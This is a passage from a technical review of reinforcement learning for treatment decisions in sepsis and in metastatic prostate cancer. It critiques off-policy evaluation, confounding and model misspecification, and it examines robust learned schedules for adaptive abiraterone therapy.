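An early critique by Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They pointed out that only the healthiest patients receive no fluids or vasopressors, so importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy on people who would probably have survived anyway. They argued that this bias could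 not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much smaller group of 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

The objection about the data is fair. But the explanation of the zero-drug result implies that the method can give a high score to a bad policy by selecting unusual patients. A policy that recommends vasopressors could also score well because the method selected a different group of unusual patients.

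Luo's results make this more likely. He scored five policies that ignore the patient's condition, using the same treatment problem and the Boston data. The doctors' actual average on that scale was 61.5.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No drugs | 84.3 | −0.9 |
| Maximum doses | −90.5 | −0.4 |
| No drugs or maximum doses, at random | 84.3 | −0.7 |
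| Any of the 25 actions at random | 86.0 | −0.6 |
| Random, in the proportions doctors used | 86.9 | −0.5 |

Under importance sampling, four of the five policies score higher than the doctors. Healthy patients may explain the scores in the first and third rows, but not the last two, because those policies usually give some drugs. Again the scores match those of individual survivors, with 84.3 for a record of 18 steps and 86.9 for one of 15. The doubly robust estimates are lower for all five policies than for the doctors, as they should be, but they are nearly the same for no treatment and the maximum dose of everything.

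The table shows that a score in the mid-80s, from this method on this kind of data, is no evidence that a policy is good, although Luo did not rescore the AI Clinician itself.

He then compared four reinforcement learning algorithms with these simple policies and with a program that only imitates doctors, under three definitions of the reward. The rankings changed with the definition. When the reward was based on an early-warning score that nurses use to detect deterioration, a deep Q-network scored −3.79 and the doctors −4.39, but choosing doses at random scored −3.84, almost as well as the network. With a reward based on organ failure, the imitation program came first on more of the evaluation measures than any reinforcement learning algorithm.

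### What the states and the records leave out

All patients in one of the 750 states get the same recommendation, although they may have different infections and respond differently to fluids. Komorowski and colleagues chose 750 as a compromise, because more than 1,000 states would have left many of them nearly empty. Even with 750 states, the 13,666 admissions used for training contain only about 197,000 four-hour steps, an average of ten for each combination of state and action, and those ten are spread across all the possible next states.

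In reply to doubts about the model's fit, Komorowski and colleagues used its transition matrix to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. The simulation is a good check that the model reproduces average results under existing treatment, but it does not test what happens when treatment changes. A model that merges two very different kinds of patient can also still get their average mortality right.

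Unmeasured confounding is a more serious problem. Doctors may stop vasopressors shortly before a patient dies because treatment looks futile, so Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose records fitted that pattern. Less obvious reasons for treatment decisions still confound the data, and more records would not remove the resulting bias.

Confounding could also explain why patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. Suppose a drug has no effect, and doctors give one unit to patients with ordinary sepsis, 10% of whom die, and either none or three units to patients with complications, 30% of whom die. A rule that recommends one unit for everybody will appear to save lives, because mortality will be lower among patients who received that dose than among those who received less or more.

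Riachi and colleagues describe a related failure in another sepsis system, built by Raghu and colleagues. Its policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues pointed out that the records contained severe patients who were treated aggressively and often did badly, but none who went untreated, so the program could not learn that withholding treatment would have been worse.

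Komorowski and colleagues tried to avoid advice of this kind by limiting the AI Clinician to actions that doctors took fairly often and dropping transitions seen fewer than five times. They reported in their reply that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen it at most 5% of the time.

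Five observations are also very few. If a dose kills one patient in five, there is a 33% chance that the first five patients to receive it will all survive. If the rule applied to each outcome separately, as its wording suggests, it would also have removed some rare deaths from the model, so that a dose followed by 40 recoveries and three immediate deaths would look perfectly safe.

### Performance in the difficult cases

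Even a reliable average could hide harm to some patients. Luo divided his test patients into 12 groups, mainly by how fast their early-warning scores changed. In some groups, reinforcement learning looked better than it did overall. In one group with fast-improving but variable scores, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, compared with −3.41 for the doctors and −3.01 for the imitation program. Luo suggests that such groups could show where the method helps most.

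This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but a weak basis for treating patients. With 12 groups and several algorithms, some large differences will arise by chance. A doctor also cannot know on admission that a patient's score will improve quickly, and the treatment itself may cause the improvement. Luo mentions grouping patients by their initial condition instead, which would avoid the second problem.

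Sivaraman and colleagues' system compares a patient with similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and recommends the combination with the lowest risk. They evaluated it on 6,928 patients whose records were not used to train it. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that its recommendations were worth 2.97 points more than the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

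In patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the system's recommendations were worth 2.98 points less than the doctors' decisions, but the interval included zero (−6.24 to 1.38). There was clearer evidence that the system did worse relative to doctors in these patients than in others, with a difference of 6.00 points (1.42 to 9.73). The system also lost its advantage where the reasonable treatments differed widely. Its advantage was about the same in patients with high organ-failure scores as in everyone else, so severity alone did not explain this.

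These estimates come from the same evaluation method that ranked random doses above the doses doctors chose, so their exact size is not very reliable. Their direction is plausible, because unusual patients have few close matches in the records. Doctors also most want advice on these patients, since guidelines already cover the straightforward cases.

### Simulated patients with individual models

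Researchers can avoid off-policy evaluation by running each policy in a simulator and observing the result. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built *MedGym*, a benchmark based on intensive-care records, with a separate simulator for each of 770 sepsis patients. Each simulator combines simplified equations for the body with a neural network fitted to that patient's record. The team trained policies on the patient's own simulator, a model of a group of similar patients, or a model of the whole population, and tested all of them on the patient's own simulator.

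The table shows the average organ-failure score (SOFA) after 96 hours, where lower is better. The first algorithm learned by interacting with the simulators and was tested on 70 patients. The other two learned from fixed sets of simulated records and were tested on 10.

| Algorithm | Patient's own model | Group model | Population model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-region method with a safety limit | 5.63 | 6.61 | 7.34 |
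| Guarded conservative Q-learning | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |
| Deep Q-network | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |

Differences between patients mattered substantially. With the first algorithm, the individual policy beat the population policy in 91% of patients, and the group policy beat it in 71%. The conservative method did better than the deep Q-network at every level, but both scored below the 5.16 achieved by the policy that generated their training records. A more basic version of conservative Q-learning did worse with group data than with population data, so data more specific to the patient did not always help.

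A real patient could not get the results in the first column. The individual policy is trained and tested on the same simulator, which uses a record that would not exist until treatment was over. The group results are similarly optimistic because Wang and colleagues grouped patients by comparing the simulators fitted to their records. Each patient also received only one course of treatment, so the simulated response to any other course depends heavily on the equations and the neural network. The benchmark gives good evidence that a single policy can be wrong for many simulated patients, but much weaker evidence about how much of the loss a hospital could recover.

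### From an estimated value to a tested treatment

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, sets out six steps between an idea for a policy and its routine use:

1. Formulation: clinicians and others affected check that the states, actions and rewards describe the real decision.
2. Identification: the researchers ask whether the records can support the comparison at all, given confounding, missing data and rare treatments.
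3. Estimation: they estimate the policy's value by several methods and compare it with simple alternatives.
4. Stress testing: they look for failures in subgroups, under other rewards and under stronger confounding.
5. Prospective study: the system first runs silently, producing advice that nobody sees, and then goes through controlled trials.
6. Monitoring: the hospital keeps checking the system after it comes into use, because patients and practice change.

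Zhao finds that the literature consists mostly of retrospective policy development. Papers on acute care commonly develop policies from one or two intensive-care databases and compare their estimated values, which places them around the third step. Zhao's review is selective and does not count how many systems have reached each step. The 2018 AI Clinician paper fits this description. It used a second database and simple comparison policies, but its headline result depended on a single evaluation method. Zhao asks for at least two methods and for the effective sample size. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

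Zhao also argues that uncertainty should change what a system does. For example, the system could withhold a recommendation, request another test or refer the decision to a senior doctor. A simple version would recommend a change of treatment only if the lower confidence bound on its benefit is above zero. Suppose the estimated benefit is 6 points with a standard error of 2 in one state, and 10 points with a standard error of 8 in another. The lower bounds are about 2 and −6, so the system would recommend the change in the first state and leave the second to the doctor, even though the estimated benefit is larger there. The insulin dosing method uses pessimistic values for a similar reason, but it always recommends a dose.

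Withholding advice in this way protects patients against sampling error but not confounding. It would also leave doctors without help in many of the complex cases where Sivaraman and colleagues found the greatest need.

Their second study shows why a trial has to test doctors and the system together. They gave 228 American critical care physicians written descriptions of complex sepsis cases, mostly with advice from the system. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when they saw a single recommended treatment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Following the recommendation every time would have achieved only 31.8%.

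When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a neighbouring dose instead, often a better one. Some said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians who saw a recommendation chose that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was bad. The physicians made these decisions on paper, and the study used experts' ratings instead of patient outcomes. Even so, an off-policy estimate that assumes doctors follow every recommendation would have been badly wrong about how these physicians performed.

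## Prostate cancer: treating the patient as an unknown in the model

Sepsis researchers have thousands of patient records but no reliable simulator. One group studying prostate cancer has the records of only 32 suitable patients, but it also has a simple two-equation theory of why treatment fails. The group can use these equations to train a program on any number of simulated patients, each different, so the program has to learn to handle differences between patients. The weakness of this approach is that every simulated patient follows the same equations.

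The patients have metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer, which means the cancer has spread and keeps growing even though treatment has cut off the body's main supply of testosterone. The drug abiraterone blocks an enzyme that tumour cells use to make their own testosterone. It often works well at first, but the cancer eventually becomes resistant. Doctors follow the disease with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that prostate cells produce.

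### Pausing a drug that still works

Doctors usually give abiraterone continuously until the cancer progresses. This removes the drug-sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with no competition for space and nutrients. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive. The review *Adaptive cancer therapy* explains that resistance uses resources that a cell could otherwise use to multiply, so sensitive cells should have the advantage when the drug is absent. They regrow during the pause and hold back the resistant cells, and their numbers fall again when treatment resumes.

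The standard rule, AT50, is to stop abiraterone when PSA falls below half its pretreatment value and restart it when PSA returns to the full pretreatment value. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 men in a pilot trial of the rule with 16 others at the same hospital who met the entry requirements but chose continuous treatment. (This Zhang is not the author of the diabetes model.) Median time to progression was 33.5 months with AT50 and 14.3 months with continuous treatment, and median survival was 58.5 and 31.3 months, respectively. The AT50 group spent 46% of the time off the drug.

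These differences are large, but the trial had only 33 patients, and they chose their own treatment. The hazard ratio for death was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.83). That interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, not the reported less than 0.001. Mistry had earlier questioned the analysis and reporting of the trial's first results, and the investigators defended both in *Response to Mistry* (2021). Results from the first fully randomised trial of adaptive therapy are due in 2027, according to *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty* (Browning, Crossley and colleagues, 2026).

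### Two equations for every patient

The model describes a tumour with $S$ sensitive and $R$ resistant cells:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=r_S\,S\left(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right),\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=r_R\,R\left(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the carrying capacity, the largest number of cells that the available space and nutrients can support, and $u$ is 1 on the drug and 0 off it. Abiraterone cuts the sensitive cells' capacity by a fraction $\lambda$ and does nothing to the resistant cells. The competition coefficient $\alpha$ measures how much one more sensitive cell slows the resistant cells' growth, compared with one more resistant cell.

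Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to the PSA records of 32 men, 17 from the trial and 15 from the comparison group. They assumed the same growth rates, competition coefficient and drug effect for every man, and let only the starting numbers of sensitive and resistant cells differ. The fit was poor for three patients, and they wrote that assuming identical parameters was "almost certainly incorrect". Letting more parameters vary improved those three fits, but they judged that doing so for everyone would overfit the data.

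The shared estimate that matters most is $\alpha=6$. The investigators had assumed about 2 when planning the trial. In the second equation, a small resistant population declines whenever $\alpha S$ exceeds $\kappa$. This requires sensitive cells to fill more than half the capacity if $\alpha$ is 2, but only more than a sixth if it is 6. If sensitive cells filled 30% of the capacity during a pause and resistant cells 1%, the resistant population would halve in about 70 days at the fitted growth rate of 0.0121 a day. On the drug, with sensitive cells down to 5%, the resistant population would double in about 83 days.

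A patient whose whole tumour starts below a sixth of the capacity gets no such decline unless the tumour grows beyond its starting size. *Adaptive High-Level Tight Control of Prostate Cancer* (2024) tuned the stopping and restarting thresholds separately for each patient and found a similar limit by simulation. If symptoms begin at or below about 19% of the PSA level at full capacity, every choice of thresholds appears to fail eventually. If they begin above that level, some choices can hold the cancer back indefinitely.

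### The patient as a hidden context

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie and colleagues used these equations to train treatment policies. They wrote the problem as a contextual MDP, a family of MDPs with one for each possible "context". The context is the patient, represented by four numbers: the starting counts $S_0$ and $R_0$, the competition coefficient $\alpha$, and a factor $\beta$ that scales both growth rates. The context is drawn at random at the start, stays fixed, and is never given to the policy.

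Every 28 days the policy chooses whether to give abiraterone until the next visit. It knows only the past treatments and the ratio of each PSA reading to the pretreatment value, from which it has to work out what kind of tumour it is treating. It must treat at the first visit and whenever PSA is at or above the pretreatment value. Progression means that the tumour has reached 120% of its starting size at a visit. If $J(\pi;c)$ is the expected number of months before progression for patient $c$ under policy $\pi$, counted up to 65 months, the basic objective is

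$$\max_\pi\;E_{c\sim\mathcal D}\big[J(\pi;c)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the population of patients. This is the weighted average that Steimle used for the risk calculators, except that the policy may use the patient's whole history. The hidden-parameter method for HIV refits its simulator to each new patient, whereas here all the learning takes place beforehand. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one visit to the next, learns from about a million simulated patients how to respond to each pattern of readings.

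For this basic policy, Xie and colleagues simulated patients by randomly varying the fitted starting counts of the 32 men. They kept $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at their point estimates, so the simulated patients differed only in the size and composition of their tumours.

#### How many patients are enough

Xie and colleagues proved two theorems about how many sampled patients a policy needs to do well on new patients from the same population. The first makes few assumptions but requires more patients than there are possible treatment histories. With ten distinguishable PSA levels and 65 monthly decisions, there are about $2\times10^{84}$ histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

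The second theorem has a far smaller requirement. With four unknown numbers per patient, halving the shortfall from the best policy takes roughly 16 times as many patients. But the theorem assumes that a small change in a patient's parameters changes the result by a proportionally small amount, which is not true of the tumour model. Progression-free time is a whole number of months, so a tiny change in a starting count can make a tumour exceed the limit one visit earlier.

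The experiments give better evidence that the policies generalise. A policy trained on a broad artificial population, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8, kept the 32 fitted patients free of progression for an average of 48.6 months, compared with 48.4 months for one trained on variations of those same patients.

### Growth between visits

On 1,000 new simulated patients, average progression-free time was 15.81 months with continuous treatment, 29.58 with AT50 and 50.35 with the learned policy. The learned policy used about as much of the drug as AT50 (30.3% of months compared with 28.7%) but gave it in about twice as many, shorter courses. Xie and colleagues also found that 28.4% of patients on AT50 progressed more than three months sooner than they would have on continuous treatment, compared with 0.2% on the learned policy.

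The harm from AT50 is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had concluded from the same equations that no man in the trial's AT50 group would have done better on continuous treatment. The monthly visits probably explain it. Without the drug, sensitive cells in a tumour far below its capacity multiply by about 1.8 in 28 days. A tumour at 45% of its starting size would reach 80% a month later, still too small for AT50 to restart treatment, and 144% the month after that. The simulation would count this as progression, even though the tumour might still respond well to abiraterone. The learned policy can avoid this outcome by restarting treatment earlier.

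In the actual trial, a man whose scans worsened during a pause went back on the drug and could return to the cycle once his scans improved. Xie and colleagues tried a similar definition of progression, counting growth only if it happened during treatment. Under this definition, AT50 achieved 52.60 months, while the learned policy and a simple rule of treating only when PSA was back at its pretreatment value both achieved 53.79 months.

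Almost all of the 21-month advantage over AT50 therefore comes from preventing tumours from growing past the limit between visits. Whether that helps patients depends on how much harm a temporarily larger tumour does. Xie and colleagues consider growth past the limit a failure of control. But in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, letting PSA rise above its starting value did no harm, because the extra sensitive cells further suppressed the resistant ones.

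AT50 is also a weak baseline under the stricter definition, because its thresholds ignore the time between visits. Gallagher and colleagues had already derived a threshold that allows for regrowth before the next visit. Xie and colleagues cite that work but compare their policies only with AT50 and continuous treatment. They also do not test a learned policy without memory, so it is unclear how much the patient's history contributes.

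### When the PSA reading is wrong

The policy reacts to PSA, although the patient's outcome depends on the tumour. In the second version of the problem, Xie and colleagues kept the same objective but added a random error to the logarithm of every PSA ratio, drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2, so a reading can be up to about 20% too low or too high. This is realistic, since PSA has to change by about 19% between two tests before a doctor can distinguish the change from ordinary variation.

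These errors cut the basic policy's average from 50.35 to 32.96 months. AT50 fell to 16.46 months, barely better than continuous treatment, because a tumour that has already reached 120% of its starting size can give a reading of 98%, and AT50 then fails to restart the drug. A policy trained with such errors achieved 44.49 months. When the readings were exact, it achieved 45.94 months, which was 4.4 months, or about 9%, less than the basic policy.

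Errors in real PSA readings may be harder to handle. Xie and colleagues drew a new error at every visit, and a policy with memory can partly average these errors out. But every ratio divides by the same pretreatment reading, so an error in that reading would shift all the later ratios in the same direction. PSA can also fail to reflect tumour size for long periods. In one of Browning and colleagues' simulations, based on a real patient's fitted error pattern, PSA stayed about 20% low for several months while the tumour did not change.

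Browning and colleagues nevertheless found that PSA errors were about as likely to lengthen as to shorten one simulated patient's time to progression under AT50. They counted progression only during treatment, which probably explains much of the difference from Xie and colleagues' result.

### Training against a changing tumour

The third version deals with errors in $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Xie and colleagues drew 32 pairs of multipliers for these parameters, which let $\alpha$ range from about 2 to 18 and $\beta$ from about 6 to 10. Every month, a simulated tumour follows one of the 32 resulting sets of dynamics. With probability $1-\rho$ chance picks the set, and with probability $\rho$ an adversary does. The adversary, $\sigma$, is a second neural network that learns to make the policy fail. The objective is

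$$\max_\pi\;\min_\sigma\;J(\pi,\sigma;\mathcal D).$$

With $\rho=0$ the parameters vary at random, and with $\rho=1$ the adversary controls every month. The table shows average progression-free time in months. The robust policy in the last column was trained with $\rho=0.25$. In each test with $\rho$ above zero, each policy faced a new adversary trained against it.

| Test condition | Continuous treatment | AT50 | Basic policy | Trained with PSA errors | Robust policy |
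|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates correct | 15.81 | 29.58 | 50.35 | 45.94 | 48.77 |
| Random shifts (ρ = 0) | 16.11 | 19.04 | 45.74 | 47.15 | 53.31 |
| Adversary in a quarter of months | 15.68 | 17.92 | 39.12 | 40.91 | 46.57 |
| Adversary in every month | 12.72 | 11.65 | 17.46 | 18.80 | 23.26 |
| PSA errors up to about 20% | 15.81 | 16.46 | 32.96 | 44.49 | 38.65 |

The robust policy gives up 1.6 months, or 3%, if the point estimates are right, but it is the best of the five policies under every shift in the dynamics. It achieved 51.06 months to the basic policy's 44.20 when the adversary acted in a tenth of months, and 38.44 to 30.98 when it acted in half of them. The policy trained on PSA errors is clearly better at handling those errors. Xie and colleagues did not report a policy trained for both problems at once.

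The result is less secure for the harshest condition, with the adversary active in every month. In this condition, the robust policy's lead shrank from 5.8 months to 1.9 on 32 new sets of dynamics that it was not trained on. Results also varied considerably between training runs, from 14.9 to 21.5 months across three runs of the basic policy and from 21.5 to 25.2 across three of the robust policy. With the adversary active in a quarter of months, however, the robust policy's lead was as large on the new dynamics as on the old.

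### Why robustness cost so little

In the diabetes model, the fully robust policy did worse than the point-estimate policy, both under the point estimates and on average across randomly sampled errors. In the prostate cancer model, the robust policy is 7.6 months better under random shifts. Several features of the problem probably contribute to this.

Treatment decisions in the prostate cancer model are reversible. Planning for the worst case requires an early transplant in the liver model, and in the diabetes model it requires starting insulin that the patient will never stop. A policy for abiraterone can pause the drug, measure how fast PSA rises and restart a month later, so it needs to rely less on worst-case assumptions.

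The training is also only mildly pessimistic. With $\rho=0.25$, the dynamics are random in three-quarters of the months, so the policy mostly learns to do well on average over varied tumours. The amount of pessimism made little difference under random shifts, where policies trained with $\rho$ at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 all gained between 7.3 and 7.7 months over the basic policy. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from variety in training rather than the adversary. A policy trained with $\rho=0$ would test this directly, but Xie and colleagues do not report one.

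The random shifts made conditions slightly easier on the whole. The multipliers for $\alpha$ average more than 1, so sensitive cells tend to suppress resistant ones more strongly than under the point estimates. The robust policy does better under random shifts than when the point estimates are right (53.31 months compared with 48.77). The basic policy still does worse under the shifts because it learned to rely on exact values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

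Finally, the dynamics change at random every month, so good and bad months tend to even out for each patient, whereas real differences between patients would persist. A man whose sensitive cells compete weakly would have a low $\alpha$ throughout his treatment, and adaptive therapy would suit him badly from the start. Some patients in the broad training population had this trait, but none of the reported tests measures how they fare. The closest is the test with the adversary in every month, which is harsher than a fixed trait because the adversary can switch to whatever does the most damage.

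### Another learned schedule

The other recent learned schedule for prostate cancer is tailored to patients whose parameters are known. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment*, studied seven men using published parameters from an earlier trial of intermittent hormone treatment. Under their rule, the tumour is measured every 30 days and, if it is above a threshold, the patient receives the drug for only part of the next cycle. They searched for the best threshold and treatment length for each man, and separately trained a reinforcement learning policy to choose between 0 and 30 days of treatment.

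For one man, Patient 25, the rule delayed progression to 2,967 days, compared with 1,844 under AT50 and 1,076 under continuous treatment. His gain over AT50, 1,123 days, was the largest among the seven men. The median gain was 37 days and the smallest was 4. Ma and colleagues' version of AT50 responds as soon as the tumour crosses a threshold, so growth between visits does not make it less effective. This may be why AT50 is much harder to improve on in their study than in Xie and colleagues' simulations.

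The learned policy did even better than the simple rule for all seven men, by up to 180 days. But Ma and colleagues trained and tested it on the same equations with the same parameters, so it is a point-estimate policy for each patient. They also tested the effect of late appointments. Thresholds tuned for perfect attendance quickly lost their benefit as delays grew. Lower thresholds remained effective when delays averaged less than a week, but were less beneficial when every patient was on time.

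### Robust to the parameters, not to the equations

Every result that Xie and colleagues report comes from one pair of equations, and their new patients and new dynamics differ only in their parameter values. In every case, PSA is proportional to tumour size apart from random error, the drug does not affect resistant cells, and sensitive cells never become resistant. Ma and colleagues make the last two assumptions as well, but warn that cells may switch to a resistant state in response to treatment. If so, the timing of treatment would affect how many resistant cells arise, and no value of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ can represent that effect.

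Some published models fall outside the planner's uncertainty set. Browning and colleagues and Ma and colleagues use equations in which a sensitive cell crowds a resistant one no more than another resistant cell does. This corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 1 in Xie and colleagues' notation, below their range of 2 to 18. These two models are not directly comparable with Xie and colleagues' model, since they include natural cell death and describe patients on a different treatment, but they show how much the strength of competition depends on the choice of equations. Browning and colleagues also could not fit their equations to 12 of the 85 patients they tried.

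A wrong equation can fit the data well. Browning and colleagues simulated a patient whose resistant cells grow half as fast on the drug as off it, treated him with AT50, and fitted the usual model, which allows them only one growth rate. The fit was good, but the fitted model's predictions for continuous treatment and for a fixed schedule of 100 days on and 100 days off were unreliable. The fitted rate is roughly an average over the schedule that produced the data:

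$$\bar r\approx\varphi\,r_{\text{on}}+(1-\varphi)\,r_{\text{off}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the share of time on the drug. Suppose the true rates are 0.006 a day on the drug and 0.012 off it. Data from patients treated 54% of the time, as in the pilot trial, would give a rate of about 0.0088. Under a new policy that treats 30% of the time, the average would be 0.0102, so resistant cells would grow 16% faster than the model predicts. Xie and colleagues' adversary cannot reproduce this error, because it picks each month's dynamics before it knows whether the policy will treat.

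More data from adaptive therapy would not easily reveal such a fault. The treatment aims to keep resistant cells rare, and while they are rare they hardly affect PSA, so successful treatment gives doctors little information about the cells that will eventually cause it to fail. Browning and colleagues proved that when resistant cells are rare, the information about their growth rate falls with the square of the resistant fraction, so reducing that fraction to a tenth reduces the information to a hundredth.

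The objective is similarly questionable. Xie and colleagues give a month the same value whether the tumour is at 10% or 119% of its starting size, although a larger tumour has more opportunity to spread. Browning and colleagues modelled the risk of spread as proportional to the tumour's surface area. For a patient in whom AT50 almost certainly delayed progression, it delayed spread in only about 27% of simulations. They call this result illustrative, and it assumes a risk so high that a tumour at full capacity would spread after 100 days on average. With a lower risk, AT50 might be the better treatment.

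An easy next test would be to run Xie and colleagues' trained policies, unchanged, in Browning and colleagues' equations, with PSA errors that last for months and resistant cells that respond to the drug.
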